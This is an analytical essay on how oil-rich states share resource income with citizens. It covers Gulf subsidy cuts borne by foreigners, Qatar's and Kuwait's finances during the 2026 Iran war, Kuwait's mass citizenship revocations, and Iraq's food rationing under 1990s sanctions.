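Gulf rulers could spare their citizens partly because they could raise money from foreigners. In Abu Dhabi, foreigners came to pay $2.85 for 1,000 litres of water, while citizens paid 46 cents. In 2017, Saudi Arabia introduced a monthly fee for each family member living with a foreign worker. According to Daoud, Crown Prince Mohammed defended the country's taxes as a way to recover money that foreigners had gained and spend it on services and salaries for citizens. Daoud adds that Kuwait has planned a fuel price rise for foreigners only.

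Foreign workers can't vote, rarely risk protesting and can lose the right to stay. They can leave, but oil revenue doesn't depend on them, so a government has more to fear from its citizens' anger than from migrants leaving.

Collecting more money from foreigners helps citizens most where foreigners greatly outnumber them. In the UAE, which has nine foreigners for every citizen, an extra $1 from each foreigner spares each citizen $9. Most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman are citizens, so their governments could not balance the budget this way. The Oxford Energy Forum similarly says that the UAE may be able to keep undercharging its few citizens for energy, but that most countries in the region cannot.

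### How secure the benefits proved

Gulf citizens still received large energy subsidies after the reforms. In 2020, Saudi Arabia spent $4.6 billion on electricity subsidies and Kuwait $1.9 billion, according to Hamaizia and Moerenhout. These two countries and the UAE gave up more income per person by selling energy cheaply than almost any other country in the region.

Citizens kept most of their benefits through the worst of the slump but can be less sure of keeping them in the next one. In 2016 the six Gulf states together needed an oil price of $47 a barrel to pay for their imports and the money that foreign workers send home. By 2024 they needed $64, by Daoud's calculation from IMF estimates. A fall to $45 would therefore hurt more now than it did in 2016.

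Coverage became narrower and more uneven. Governments charged foreigners more and divided citizens by income and employer, so two Saudi neighbours with the same electricity bill may now receive quite different levels of help. Tying help to income directs at least some of it to people who need it, but tying it to a state job ignores need and excludes citizens who took private jobs, as their governments had urged.

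None of the published rules made loyalty a condition of payment. But the state can dismiss its employees, and as repression increased, a Saudi who objected to a cut risked losing far more than the benefit.

Redress was weakest of all. In 2016 a Kuwaiti court annulled the petrol price rise, but the government kept the higher prices in force on appeal. Elsewhere people mostly had to complain and hope for a decree. Mohammed bin Salman once said of changes to Saudi benefits that "the king cannot just wake up and decide to do something", meaning that a king needs the consent of notable citizens. The state employees who lost 1,000 riyals a month in 2020 had no vote on the decision and no realistic way to challenge it in court, and most were not notable citizens. The 500 riyals they will receive from January 2027 also depend on a royal order.

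## Small citizen populations: Brunei, Qatar and Kuwait

Welfare worth $10,000 a year per citizen costs $3 billion for 300,000 citizens and $200 billion for 20 million. A modest gas exporter can afford $3 billion, but $200 billion would take all of the Saudi government's oil revenue in a good recent year. Brunei, Qatar and Kuwait can therefore give each citizen benefits that Saudi Arabia could not afford.

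In the earlier payoff calculation, sharing benefited the ruler only if welfare multiplied his chance of survival by more than a threshold, which rises with the share of revenue spent on welfare. Before the 2026 war, Qatar's government collected about $47 billion a year from oil and gas and had roughly 350,000 citizens. Giving each citizen $5,000 would cost $1.75 billion, so the threshold is 1.04. For the same package in Saudi Arabia, which has 19.6 million citizens and oil revenue of about $180 billion, the threshold is 2.2. The spending would therefore be justified in Qatar if it made the ruler slightly safer, but in Saudi Arabia it would have to more than double his chance of survival.

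But an emir whose chance of survival already exceeds 0.96 would gain nothing by paying, even at Qatar's low threshold. Having few citizens makes generosity cheap but doesn't give a ruler a reason for it.

### Income and savings per citizen

The table compares the three states with Saudi Arabia before the war. All the figures are approximate.

| State | Citizens | Yearly oil and gas income per citizen | Fund assets per citizen | Yearly spending per citizen the fund could support indefinitely |
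|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brunei | 340,000 | $9,000 | $175,000 | $3,500 |
| Kuwait | 1.55 million | $31,000 | $645,000 | $12,900 |
| Qatar | 350,000 | $135,000 | $1.4 million | $28,600 |
| Saudi Arabia | 19.6 million | $8,000 to $10,000 | $46,000 | $900 |

Kuwait's oil income is about nine-tenths of the 16.5 billion dinars of total revenue reported in Xinhua's *Kuwait's actual budget deficit widens 13.2 pct in 2025-2026 fiscal year* (2026). Qatar's annual income is estimated as four times its revenue for the third quarter of 2025, calculated from the figures in Haberler's *Katar bütçesi Hürmüz kriziyle ilk 9 ayda 54,3 milyar riyal açık verdi* (2026). The number of Qatari citizens is also an estimate. If there are 400,000, the income would be about $118,000 each. By outside estimates, the funds hold roughly $60 billion in Brunei, $1 trillion in Kuwait, $500 billion in Qatar and $900 billion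 in Saudi Arabia. The Saudi fund has put much of its money into projects at home, which would be hard to sell in a crisis.

The last column assumes that each fund earns 4% a year after inflation and that the number of citizens grows by 2% a year. The fund must then grow by 2% a year to keep assets per citizen constant, so only the other 2% is available to spend.

Brunei's position is weaker than its reputation suggests. Its yearly income per citizen is about the same as Saudi Arabia's and not far above Equatorial Guinea's $8,000 per head, in a small oil state whose ruler shared little. Brunei can afford more than Saudi Arabia mainly because of its savings.

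Population growth reduces all these figures even if a country keeps selling the same amount of oil. Kuwait had just under a million citizens in 2005, so a package worth $10,000 per citizen would have cost about $10 billion. It would now cost $15.5 billion, even after the government's mass revocations of citizenship. If total income stays the same and the citizen population grows by 2% a year, income per citizen falls by a third in 20 years.

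### Brunei under emergency rule

Brunei has no personal income tax. Its government provides free schooling and almost free medical care, subsidises fuel, electricity and rice, and helps citizens buy homes. It has paid old-age pensions since 1955. Few welfare systems that depend on resource income have lasted as long.

Brunei also came close to a revolution. In 1962 the left-wing Brunei People's Party won almost every elected seat in the country's first elections. That December its armed wing rebelled, and British troops flown in from Singapore put down most of the revolt within days. The sultan suspended parts of the constitution and took emergency powers, which he and his son, Hassanal Bolkiah, have renewed ever since.

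The People's Party was the kind of centre-seeking threat that Eibl and Hertog think leads oil-rich rulers to provide welfare. But the timing only partly fits their argument, because the pensions began a year before the party existed and seven years before the revolt. Fear of another revolt may explain why the sultans kept and expanded these benefits, but not why they introduced them.

Bruneians have very little redress. The sultan is also prime minister, finance minister and defence minister, and he appoints the members of the legislature. Since 2004 the constitution has stated that he can do no wrong in either a personal or an official capacity, so he cannot be sued.

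After oil prices fell in 2014, Brunei's government ran deficits that exceeded 10% of economic output in some years, but it did not introduce an income tax. People who had not yet found a job bore more of the losses. By 2017 more than a quarter of young people in the labour force were unemployed. In 1993 the government had similarly replaced state pensions with savings accounts for newly hired officials while letting existing officials keep their pensions.

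### The Prince Jefri affair

Brunei's savings would be larger if not for Prince Jefri, the sultan's younger brother. He was finance minister from 1986 to 1997 and also ran the Brunei Investment Agency, the state's sovereign wealth fund. In 1998 his private conglomerate, Amedeo, collapsed with debts of several billion dollars. The government accused him of taking $14.8 billion from the agency. Jefri denied wrongdoing and said the sultan had approved the payments.

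The government sued him in 2000 and soon settled in return for much of his property. He then resisted handing some of it over, and in 2007 the Privy Council in London, which hears some appeals from Brunei, ruled against him.

Brunei had roughly 220,000 citizens in 1998, so $14.8 billion was about $67,000 for each of them. Under the table's assumptions, that sum could have paid every citizen about $1,300 a year indefinitely. The state recovered part of the money, and citizens kept their schools, hospitals and exemption from income tax.

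The agency published no accounts, so Bruneians could not have noticed the money leaving. They also could not have gone to court to get it back. The case began because the sultan turned against his brother, and it ended on terms the sultan accepted. If the brothers had not fallen out, the public might never have heard about it.

### What Kuwait and Qatar provide

Kuwait began exporting oil in 1946 and was building free schools and hospitals by the 1950s. Its government also bought land from citizens at inflated prices, which spread oil money quickly but favoured families that already owned land. State jobs, cheap electricity, subsidised food and housing support followed.

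Kuwait's welfare benefits have survived a complete loss of oil income. After Iraq invaded in August 1990, the government in exile supported Kuwaitis abroad for seven months from the country's foreign investments. It used the same savings to rebuild after the war.

In January 2011 the emir of Kuwait gave every citizen 1,000 dinars, about $3,600, and more than a year of free basic food. The cash cost about $4 billion. Giving the same amount to every Saudi citizen would have cost about $67 billion.

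Large savings are useful only if a government can spend them. In August 2020 Kuwait's finance minister warned that the treasury could not pay salaries beyond October, although the state owned hundreds of billions of dollars in foreign assets. Most of that money was in the Future Generations Fund, which the government could not use to pay its bills, and the elected assembly had refused to let it borrow. Officials got through the crisis by selling assets from the treasury's own reserve to the fund for cash.

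Qatar's current level of benefits is more recent. The country has exported oil since 1949, but it became extremely rich only when the gas plants it had borrowed heavily to build in the 1990s began to make money. Citizens get free schooling, health care, power and water, and many also receive land and interest-free loans to build on it. In February, the IMF (2026) was still urging Qatar to introduce VAT.

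Foreigners have absorbed cuts in Qatar, as elsewhere in the Gulf. During the 2020 pandemic, the finance ministry told state bodies to spend 30% less on their non-Qatari employees by cutting their pay or dismissing them.

### Qatar's gas exports stop

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026. In 2014 the price of oil had fallen for every exporter, but this time energy prices were high and some Gulf states could not ship their cargoes. Saudi Arabia and the UAE sent oil through pipelines that avoid the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Gulf, but Qatar and Kuwait had no such route.

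Four days into the war, an Iranian strike hit Ras Laffan, where Qatar liquefies its gas for export, and a second attack in March cut export capacity by 17%, according to *Qatar Implements Sweeping Spending Cuts Amid Regional Conflict* (Lion, 2026), a summary of Financial Times reporting. Qatar suspended production of liquefied gas, its main source of income. The state energy company expects repairs to take three to five years, according to *Qatar's economy to jump 15 per cent in 2027* (Cabral, 2026).

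The Qatari government's oil and gas revenue fell 75% year on year in the third quarter, to 10.7 billion riyals ($2.9 billion), Haberler reports. That was about $8,400 per citizen, down from about $34,000. The economy shrank 15.7% year on year in the second quarter and 11.8% in the third, according to Arab News' *IMF raises Qatar’s 2026 GDP forecast, sees 14.5% contraction* (2026). Business outside oil and gas still grew by about 3% in the first half of the year.

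Qatar's government responded by running a deficit. It spent 46.8 billion riyals in the second quarter of 2026 and collected 25.6 billion, according to Gulf Times' *Q2 budget deficit hits QR21.2bn* (2026). Salaries were 17.6 billion, more than two-thirds of revenue, although many state employees are foreigners. By the end of June the deficit was larger than the government had planned for the whole year, as Euronews' *Qatar’s budget deficit more than doubles amid LNG disruption* (2026) notes. The third quarter added 22.8 billion, according to The Peninsula's *State budget posts QR22.8 billion deficit in Q3 2026* (2026).

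The deficit for the nine months was 54.3 billion riyals ($14.9 billion), about 3% of the sovereign wealth fund. If the deficit continued at the third quarter's pace, the fund could cover it for 20 years without earning anything, provided it could sell its assets at their estimated value.

A country with 20 million citizens and the same deficit per citizen, about $43,000, would have had to find some $850 billion in nine months. A fund the size of Qatar's would have run out in less than six months.

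### Who bore the cuts

Qatar's government cut foreign aid by about 85% and the budgets of state bodies by up to 30%, according to Lion's summary. On 25 August the foreign ministry's spokesman said the 30% reductions were precautionary and did not cover salaries or capital projects (The Peninsula, *Talk of 30% budgets reduction related to precautionary measures*, 2026). The largest known percentage cut therefore fell on people in other countries, who have no political power over Qatar's rulers.

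The government was probably saving money before these reports appeared. Its second-quarter spending was about 16% less than a quarter of its planned $61 billion annual budget, though governments seldom spend evenly over the year. A 30% cut to a hospital's or university's running costs could eventually affect citizens, even if the government pays every salary on time.

Kuwait's oil industry was largely paralysed for months, according to Arab News' *‘Biggest crisis for oil sector’* (2026). In October, the IMF forecast that Kuwait's economy would shrink by 16.7% in 2026, more than Qatar's, as EconoTimes' *IMF Forecasts Double-Digit 2026 GDP Contractions in Four Oil Exporters* (2026) reports. The government still kept subsidies for basic goods in its 2026/27 budget, according to Arab Times' *Subsidies continue to ease Kuwaiti citizens' troubles* (2026).

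Kuwait was overspending before the war. Xinhua reported spending of 23.6 billion dinars and a deficit of 7.1 billion ($23.1 billion) for the fiscal year that ended in March 2026, only about a month of which came after the fighting began. That is nearly $50,000 of spending and $15,000 of deficit per citizen. The deficit makes Kuwait look poorer than it is, because the budget leaves out its investment income. A 4% return on $1 trillion of investments would be $40 billion a year.

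On 2 September a decree by the emir ended the ban on borrowing from the Future Generations Fund but kept borrowing within strict caps, according to MEED's *Kuwait ends ban on borrowing from wealth fund* (2026). By late November several economic indicators were back at or near their pre-war levels, according to a National Bank of Kuwait report in the newspaper Al-Anba (2026).

Gulf governments were raising subsidies and social support that month to protect households from higher food and energy prices, according to Đại Đoàn Kết's *Vùng Vịnh tăng trợ cấp chi phí sinh hoạt cho người dân* (2026). In Saudi Arabia the new payments came with higher utility charges, but on the whole, rulers who had lost much of their income were trying to spend more on citizens.

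This is impressive evidence of stability, but it covers only nine months. The IMF assumes in its forecast that the Strait of Hormuz will begin to reopen in March 2027. Tarek Youssef, a researcher at the Middle East Council on Global Affairs, expected the Qatari government to consider deeper cuts for 2027 if the war lasted into the fourth quarter.

### Votes did not protect these benefits

The war also bears on whether elected assemblies protect welfare, a question the 2016 cuts did not settle. In 2026 Kuwait had no assembly. Qatar held its only legislative election in 2021 and abolished such elections by referendum in 2024.

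Kuwait's government kept its subsidies even without an assembly, which strengthens the case that money did more than votes to protect them in 2016. The comparison is imperfect because a ruler has unusual reasons to keep citizens' support while the country is under missile attack. The assembly's absence might matter more after the war, when the government has to decide who will pay for it.

### Reserves or small numbers?

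Bahrain shows that a small citizen population is not enough to make welfare secure. It has about half as many citizens as Kuwait, yet it is the weakest of the six Gulf monarchies. Lion reports that its foreign currency reserves fell from $6 billion in March to just over $2 billion by June, even after Abu Dhabi provided a $5.4 billion currency swap in April. The IMF wants Bahrain to repair its budget because its reserves are smaller than its neighbours', according to Arab News' *IMF identifies 6 buffers helping Gulf economies withstand oil shocks* (2026).

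Saudi Arabia has far more citizens than any of these states, yet *From war shock to comeback* (Salman, 2026) reports that the IMF thinks Saudi Arabia and the UAE have enough in reserve to loosen their budgets. In 2026, savings and a pipeline to another coast predicted which governments would run short of money better than the number of citizens did.

However, these states were able to save partly because they have few citizens. Qatar's government could give its citizens nearly everything they usually asked for and still have money left in most years. A government with Saudi Arabia's population finds it much harder to save because it has many more people who need hospitals and other services. Bahrain has few citizens but too little oil to have built up a large fund. So I expect provision to hold up best where rents per citizen have been high for decades, which is not true of every state with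 a small population.

### Kinship, foreign protection and fear

Rulers of small states may also share resource income because they know the people they rule. A Kuwaiti or Qatari with a complaint can often find a relative who knows an official, or raise it at one of the open receptions that leading families hold. This gives some citizens an informal means of redress, though it works best for people from prominent families. Close ties within a ruling family can also do the public serious harm, as they did in Brunei and Equatorial Guinea.

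Foreign protection has mattered more. British troops kept Brunei's sultan in power in 1962, and an American-led coalition restored Kuwait's emir in 1991. Without the coalition, Iraq would have kept Kuwait's oil, and Kuwaitis would have had little assurance that Saddam Hussein would pay their benefits. But foreign protection also makes a ruler less dependent on his own people as soldiers, which weakens one of his reasons to share the oil income with them.

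Protectors can also bring danger. Qatar hosts a large American air base, and Iran struck the Gulf states in retaliation for American and Israeli attacks. In 2017 Qatar's neighbours Saudi Arabia and the UAE led an embargo against it, and its sovereign wealth fund brought home more than $20 billion to steady the economy, according to Lion. A country with a few hundred thousand citizens cannot defend itself alone, and much of Qatar's income passes through one industrial site that a few missiles can disable.

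There is clearer evidence that fear of unrest has led rulers to give citizens more. In 1963 Qataris went on strike against the ruling family's privileges. The emir jailed or exiled the leaders, then gave poorer citizens land and loans. Kuwait's emir announced his 2011 grant three days after protesters drove out Tunisia's president, although officially it marked national anniversaries.

Later that year Qatar raised the basic pay of its civilian state employees by 60%, though it had seen no significant protests at home. The emir may have been trying to prevent unrest, or he may have had money to spare. The two explanations are hard to tell apart in a state this rich, because the raise costs the ruler so little that even a slight worry about unrest would justify it.

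That is also why these states' good record is weak evidence of what their rulers would do if sharing became expensive. Qatar's government has not yet had to choose between its citizens' salaries and something its ruler badly wants. Brunei may face such a choice sooner, since its income per citizen has already fallen to the Saudi level and its oilfields are ageing. A Qatari citizen's share of the national fund is worth about $1.4 million on paper, but citizens cannot withdraw any of it, inspect the fund's full accounts or vote out its managers.

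## Who counts as a citizen entitled to benefits

A ruler who cannot increase resource income can still reduce the number of citizens who share it. Suppose a state spends $20 billion a year on benefits for one million citizens, or $20,000 each. The ruler could save $1 billion by cutting everyone's benefits by 5%, which would anger all one million. Or he could save the same amount by striking 50,000 people off the list of citizens, leaving benefits unchanged for the other 950,000. If he instead shared the savings among those who remain, each would gain about $1,050 a year.

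Where benefits depend on citizenship, a ruler who decides who is a citizen can end people's benefits by revoking their citizenship. The ruler can also use revocation to punish critics, because a single decree can take away a critic's job, home and passport. Kuwait's government has done both since 2024, on a scale with few precedents since the Second World War.

### How Kuwait added citizens

Kuwait's 1959 nationality law created two kinds of citizen. People whose families had settled there before 1920 were citizens "by origin". Others could naturalise, for example through long residence, distinguished service or marriage to a Kuwaiti man.

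Some members of Kuwait's ruling family used to benefit from adding citizens. New Lines Magazine's *Kuwait Is Stripping Its People of Citizenship at an Unprecedented Rate* reports that in the 1960s and 1970s Jaber al-Ali al-Sabah, who hoped to become emir, registered large numbers of Bedouin as citizens by origin to build a loyal bloc in parliament. The Bedouin share of voters rose from 21% in 1963 to 45% in 1975. Lower-ranking officials traded in citizenship. In one story the magazine heard, a stateless shepherd gave an official three sheep in exchange for the file of an applicant nobody could find.

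When Kuwait's ruling family needed support after the Iraqi occupation, a 1994 law made the children of naturalised citizens full citizens by origin. But the Bedouin, who had been loyal to the family, became the largest part of the parliamentary opposition. Emir Mishal, who took power in December 2023, has been reversing the expansion of citizenship.

### The revocations since 2024

Kuwait's campaign to revoke citizenship began on 4 March 2024 by targeting eleven people, including the exiled founder of an Islamist party. The government soon opened a hotline for Kuwaitis to report suspected forgers and dual nationals. After the emir dissolved parliament that May, he could rewrite the nationality law by decree.

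In December 2024 Kuwait's emir almost entirely ended citizenship by marriage, according to Kuwait Times' *Kuwait nationality law amended*. The new grounds for revoking citizenship included "moral turpitude" and criticism of the emir, according to Middle East Eye's *Kuwait citizenship crackdown leaves widows stateless and critics in exile*.

Decree-Law 52, which took effect on 13 April 2026, went further. According to Arab Times' *Revised law redefines who qualifies as Kuwaiti citizen* (2026), a woman who was naturalised by marriage and has no children now loses her citizenship if her husband dies or the marriage ends. A woman with children loses it if she then marries a foreigner. The decree also repealed the 1994 law, so the descendants of naturalised citizens count as naturalised themselves.

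In July the government abolished naturalisation, according to *Kuwait’s citizenship law overhaul amid mass revocations and growing human rights concerns*, by the rights group ADHRB. In August, Decree-Law 79 took the vote away from all naturalised citizens, who had previously gained it after 30 years (text in Ajel News, *Kuwait issues decree amending nationality law*, 2026). Many people who had become full citizens under the 1994 law therefore lost that status in April and the vote in August, although Kuwait had no parliament to elect.

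Women naturalised by marriage are the largest group to have lost citizenship. The Newsroom Initiative, which tracks decrees in Kuwait's official gazette, estimates that 31,703 of them lost it between 12 December 2024 and 8 February 2025. ARY News' *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 2,193 in new decrees* cites official data showing that 38,505 women gained citizenship by marriage between 1993 and 2020. The two figures cover different periods, because the cancellations applied to citizenship granted as far back as 1987, but the government seems to have revoked the citizenship of most of these women in about two months.

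Kuwait also took citizenship from people it had once honoured for their services, including a well-known singer and the goalkeeper from its 1982 World Cup team. In April 2026 it began taking citizenship from people with Kuwaiti mothers and foreign fathers. Other decrees were plainly punishments. One in July revoked the citizenship of five exiled activists, according to the Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Authorities continue to use nationality as a political weapon against dissidents* (2026).

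### How many people have lost citizenship

The published figures measure different things. Each decree revokes the citizenship of the people it names and of those who acquired citizenship through them, usually without listing the second group. The table draws on New Lines, Middle East Eye and The National's *Kuwait’s mass citizenship revocations explained*.

| Date | Number | What it counts | Source |
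|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | Over 35,000 | Reported revocations | The National |
| March 2025 | About 42,000 | Reported revocations | The National |
| August 2025 | Close to 50,000 | The interior minister's figure | New Lines Magazine |
| Late 2025 | Up to 200,000 | Campaigners' estimate of everyone affected | Middle East Eye |
| 15 April 2026 | 71,059 | Cases in gazette decrees, counted by the Newsroom Initiative | New Lines Magazine |
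| April 2026 | 250,000 to 300,000 | A Kuwaiti academic's estimate, including dependants | New Lines Magazine |

The gazette count is the most reliable, and it equals 4.6% of Kuwait's 1.545 million citizens. Decrees in June added another 2,192 people to it, according to Arab Times' *Kuwait Strips Citizenship from 2,192 Individuals* (2026). The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 415 people in latest crackdown* (2026) reports a further round in October, and Arab Times' *Kuwait Revokes Citizenship of 33 Individuals* (2026) reports one on 6 December.

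The estimate of 250,000 to 300,000 is much weaker, although rights groups often repeat it. It comes from an anonymous academic, and New Lines says later sources confirmed it. Most of the women naturalised by marriage would have had no dependants who lost citizenship with them, because their children are Kuwaiti through their fathers. For the estimate to be right, the other 39,000 or so people would need to have had four to six dependants each. That is possible in large families where citizenship passed to grandchildren, but nobody has published a count.

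### What people lose with their citizenship

Under Decree-Law 52, people who lose their citizenship on any of several grounds also lose every benefit that came with it.

Kuwait's government says it treats them better than this. Its delegation told a UN committee in August that these people could keep working and receive pensions and education, according to UN Geneva's *Experts of the Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination Note Kuwait's* (2026). But an official memorandum quoted in Arab Times' *Kuwait amends Article 16 of Nationality Law with new decree* leaves health care and schooling to the cabinet, which can change its decisions.

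Stockwood (2026), in *Revised nationality legislation violates basic human rights requirements*, a report for the Gulf Centre for Human Rights, describes people who lost their Kuwaiti nationality and then lost access to banks, clinics and pensions because they no longer had a valid identity card. They must sign a "voluntary" waiver of their nationality and then have a year to recover an old nationality or find a new one. Many had given up their previous citizenship to become Kuwaiti, because Kuwait forbids dual nationality.

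In *Denaturalization in Kuwait*, a Jadaliyya discussion among four scholars, one scholar writing under a pseudonym reports that some families can keep their children in state schools but cannot enrol younger siblings. People accused of fraud must repay the benefits they received.

Kuwait's interior minister has said that women naturalised by marriage will regain their privileges only if their "security file is clean". This makes good behaviour an explicit condition of welfare. Middle East Eye reports that Iman, a divorced woman born in Kuwait, said in an online discussion that she would recover her citizenship through the law. The authorities cut off her phone and her state health care, and later deported her to Egypt without her children.

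### No appeal to a court

The government created a committee to hear grievances in March 2025, a year after the campaign began, and opened an online portal that May. *The Resurgence of Large-scale Deprivation of Nationality* (Fripp, 2025), a barrister's analysis, found little evidence that the portal worked. It also found that people had no real chance to answer the case against them before the government decided.

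Decree-Law 52 then declared all nationality decisions "acts of sovereignty" that no court can review. Four months later, the head of Kuwait's delegation told the UN committee that the constitution guarantees everyone access to the courts. In this respect a foreign worker, who can sue over an unpaid wage, is better protected than a Kuwaiti who has lost citizenship. Bahrain has also barred its courts from reviewing nationality decisions, according to The Law Reporters' *Bahrain Approves Amendments to Judicial Authority Law on Nationality* (2026).

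After Kuwait's 2016 election, some members of parliament proposed giving judges the power to revoke citizenship, which could have given Kuwaitis more protection. The Group of 80, a lobby of citizens by origin, campaigned against the proposal and helped defeat it.

### Fraud, savings or politics?

Kuwait's government says it is removing people who obtained citizenship by fraud or illegally kept another nationality. Some of the alleged fraud is real, and a person falsely registered as a member of a family can draw benefits for decades. The interior minister has also said the reforms would stop welfare abuse (Sergie, 2026, *Kuwait plans new citizenship law following crackdown*).

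But this does not explain why the government took citizenship from tens of thousands of wives who had followed the law at the time. When an interviewer asked about artists naturalised for their services, the interior minister named no offence and replied that they had already been paid for their work.

Critics suspect that the government wants to save money. Andrew McIntosh of the rights group Salam told Middle East Eye that the campaign was partly a way to keep welfare affordable. Kuwait has a large deficit, and Sergie puts salaries and subsidies at 80% of the budget, which would be about 18.9 billion dinars in 2025/26. If all of that went to citizens in equal shares, and everyone who lost citizenship lost their whole share, removing 71,059 people would save about 0.9 billion dinars a year, an eighth of the deficit. Removing 300,000 would save about 3.7 billion, or half of it. The real savings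 must be much smaller, because foreigners receive some of this money and many of those affected have kept their jobs or pensions.

The timing also suggests that money was not the main motive. When Iran began attacking Kuwait in February 2026, the government stopped its weekly announcements, then resumed them within days of the April ceasefire. A government that mainly wanted to save money had more reason to continue while it could not export its oil. The pause makes more sense if the emir needed citizens' loyalty during the attacks, as his predecessors had in 1961 and 1991.

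Claire Beaugrand, a scholar of Kuwait's stateless population, argues in Jadaliyya that the emir wants a smaller and more obedient citizenry and is undoing the political rise of the Bedouin and other latecomers. A political motive fits the loss of voting rights better than a financial one does. The two motives are compatible, though, since removing opponents from the citizenry also saves the cost of their benefits.

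### The Bidun

Kuwait has a large stateless population, the Bidun (from the Arabic for "without nationality"). Many are from nomadic families who did not obtain citizenship when the state first registered its people. The UK Home Office's *Country policy and information note* (2024) gives estimates of their number ranging from 83,000 to 120,000. The government calls them illegal residents and says they are hiding their true nationalities.

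Before 1990 the Bidun filled most of the lowest ranks of Kuwait's army. This should have given them bargaining power, but their service never won them citizenship, and after the Iraqi invasion the government accused them of treason. According to figures cited at the UN committee, their numbers fell from 220,000 in 1991 to 85,000 in 2018. The delegation said that some had gone home or sought asylum elsewhere.

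According to the delegation, the Bidun have had free health care since 2011, and about 35,000 of their children are in education. One Bidun man told New Lines that he felt better off than people who had just lost their citizenship, because he had a job and had learned to cope.

### Foreign workers

As of January 2025, 68% of Kuwait's residents were not citizens, according to the Global Detention Project (2026), which cites official statistics. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the share is close to nine in ten. A member of a UN committee said that migrants made up 85% of Kuwait's labour force, which implies that citizens hold about 15% of the jobs. Citizens nonetheless have nearly the whole claim on the oil income.

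Kuwait's case suggests that people may not share in a country's wealth even when its economy needs them. Kuwait could not run without migrants, but employers can replace any one of them with someone from a poorer country, and the interior ministry can deport workers on vague grounds such as "public interest". UN committee members cited reports that Kuwait expelled around 40,000 people in 2025. Its delegation replied that Kuwait deports people only in grave cases.

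Before the Iraqi invasion, Kuwait had a Palestinian community of about 400,000 that had lived there for decades. After the war, the state expelled most of them within months on suspicion of disloyalty. It could withstand the disruption because its income came from oil.

Many migrants in Kuwait cannot leave freely, unlike the merchants in Moore's account of taxation. Since July 2025, those working for private firms have needed their employer's permission to leave the country. Migrants can claim the wages they are owed, but their work does not entitle them to any of the rents. The delegation counted about 43,000 complaints about late pay between 2022 and 2025.

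### Whether the remaining citizens gain

Remaining citizens could gain financially from the revocations. If Kuwait kept total benefits the same and removed 4.6% of the recipients entirely, everyone else would get 4.8% more. But the government runs a deficit, so any savings have probably gone towards reducing it.

The possible gain still gives citizens a reason to want others excluded. The Group of 80 campaigned for citizenship revocations years before they became policy, and an earlier nativist politician accused Bedouin Kuwaitis of being Saudis who had come for the country's wealth. The hotline also gave people leverage over one another. New Lines heard of a family that repeatedly demanded thousands of dinars from a man their father had registered under a dead son's name.

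The historian Alex Boodrookas warns in Jadaliyya against assuming that Gulf citizens only want a larger share of the oil money. Kuwaitis openly debated wider access to citizenship in the 1960s and 1970s, and in 2011 the Bidun protested at the same time as citizens who were angry about corruption. Few people have spoken up for those losing citizenship now. Fear is an obvious reason, since criticising the emir is itself a ground for revocation.

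Resistance is harder still because the government's gazette publishes a few hundred or a few thousand names at a time, often from a single category, whereas a rise in the price of petrol affects everyone at once. After each list of revocations, everyone else can hope that the campaign will stop there.

Citizens who are safe for now may also lose in the long run. According to Beaugrand, members of parliament from the newer groups had pressed hardest for open public accounts and a wider distribution of the oil wealth. With those members removed from politics, the remaining citizens will have fewer allies when the government next wants to cut benefits. The ban on judicial review also covers citizens by origin, some of whom have already lost their nationality. A young man whose family had broken no rules told New Lines that he could wake up one day and no longer be Kuwaiti.

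## Iraq's food ration under UN sanctions

Kuwait's government has used its records of citizens to take benefits away. In the 1990s, Iraq used similar records to feed nearly everyone in the territory it controlled, whatever their nationality. Saddam Hussein's government had lost most of its rent because it could sell very little oil, but it still kept its people from starving. It also used their need for food to control them.

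### From cheap food to rationed food

Oil made up over 90% of Iraq's exports, and the country imported roughly 70% of its food (Dyson and Cetorelli, 2017, *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq*). Before 1990 the government imported most staples itself and sold them cheaply to anyone. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and within days the UN Security Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq. A few weeks later, the Iraqi government replaced unlimited cheap food with a fixed monthly ration.

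*Hunger and Poverty in Iraq, 1991* (Drèze and Gazdar 1992) describes how the ration worked. Each household registered with the government and received a ration card with coupons, one for each type of food. Every month someone took the card to a local agent, usually a grocer, handed over the coupons and bought the food at a low official price. The agent kept 10% of the sales and exchanged the coupons for more supplies. Iraq had 48,023 of these agents in August 1991.

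The coupons made it hard for agents to cheat. Agents could not get food from the government without them, and customers would not hand them over without getting food in return. Because everyone over the age of one had the same ration, people also knew what an agent owed them. The government punished dishonest agents severely.

In August 1991 the monthly ration for one person was 8 kg of flour, 1.5 kg each of rice and sugar, and small amounts of cooking oil and tea. Babies received formula if their mothers could not breastfeed. A family of six with one baby paid about 11 dinars for food that would have cost 219 dinars in the market. The difference, 208 dinars, was almost as much as the 240 dinars a month that a family could expect from two earners on a government clerk's wage.

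### How much food it supplied

In April 1991 the Security Council let Iraq import food again, but Iraq still could not export oil to pay for it. That August the Council offered to allow $1.6 billion of oil sales over six months, with the UN supervising how Iraq spent the money. The government refused for years, hoping that sanctions would end altogether, according to *Pre-modern, Modern and Post-modern Famine in Iraq* (Gazdar, 2002). It gave in only in 1996, when the economy was close to collapse. Under the resulting oil-for-food programme, Iraq could spend its oil revenue only on imports that the UN approved. The first food arrived in March 1997, according to Chatham House's *Iraq* (1998).

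The table combines estimates from Drèze and Gazdar's study, Gazdar's later article and Blaydes's *State of Repression* (2018), which draws on captured archives of the ruling Ba'th Party. The last column compares the ration with the 3,375 calories available per person per day in 1987–88.

| Period | Daily calories per person | Share of the 1987–88 food supply |
|---|---|---|
| War of early 1991 | About 1,000, where food arrived | 30% |
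| August 1991 | 1,400 | 41% |
| 1993–95 | 1,295 | 38% |
| 1996 | 1,200 | 36% |
| 1997–98 (oil-for-food) | 2,030 | 60% |

The figures for 1993–95 and 1997–98 are close to other estimates of the ration alone, so they probably leave out food that people bought. The ration was a somewhat larger share of what people had eaten before the crisis than the table suggests, because households waste some of the food available to them. Drèze and Gazdar put that share at a little under half in August 1991.

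Sources disagree about the worst period. MERIP's *Intervention, Sovereignty and Responsibility* (1995) reports that the government cut rations by an average of 40% in September 1994. Blaydes reports a one-third cut in 1995 and cites an estimate that the ration then supplied only 1,100 calories a day.

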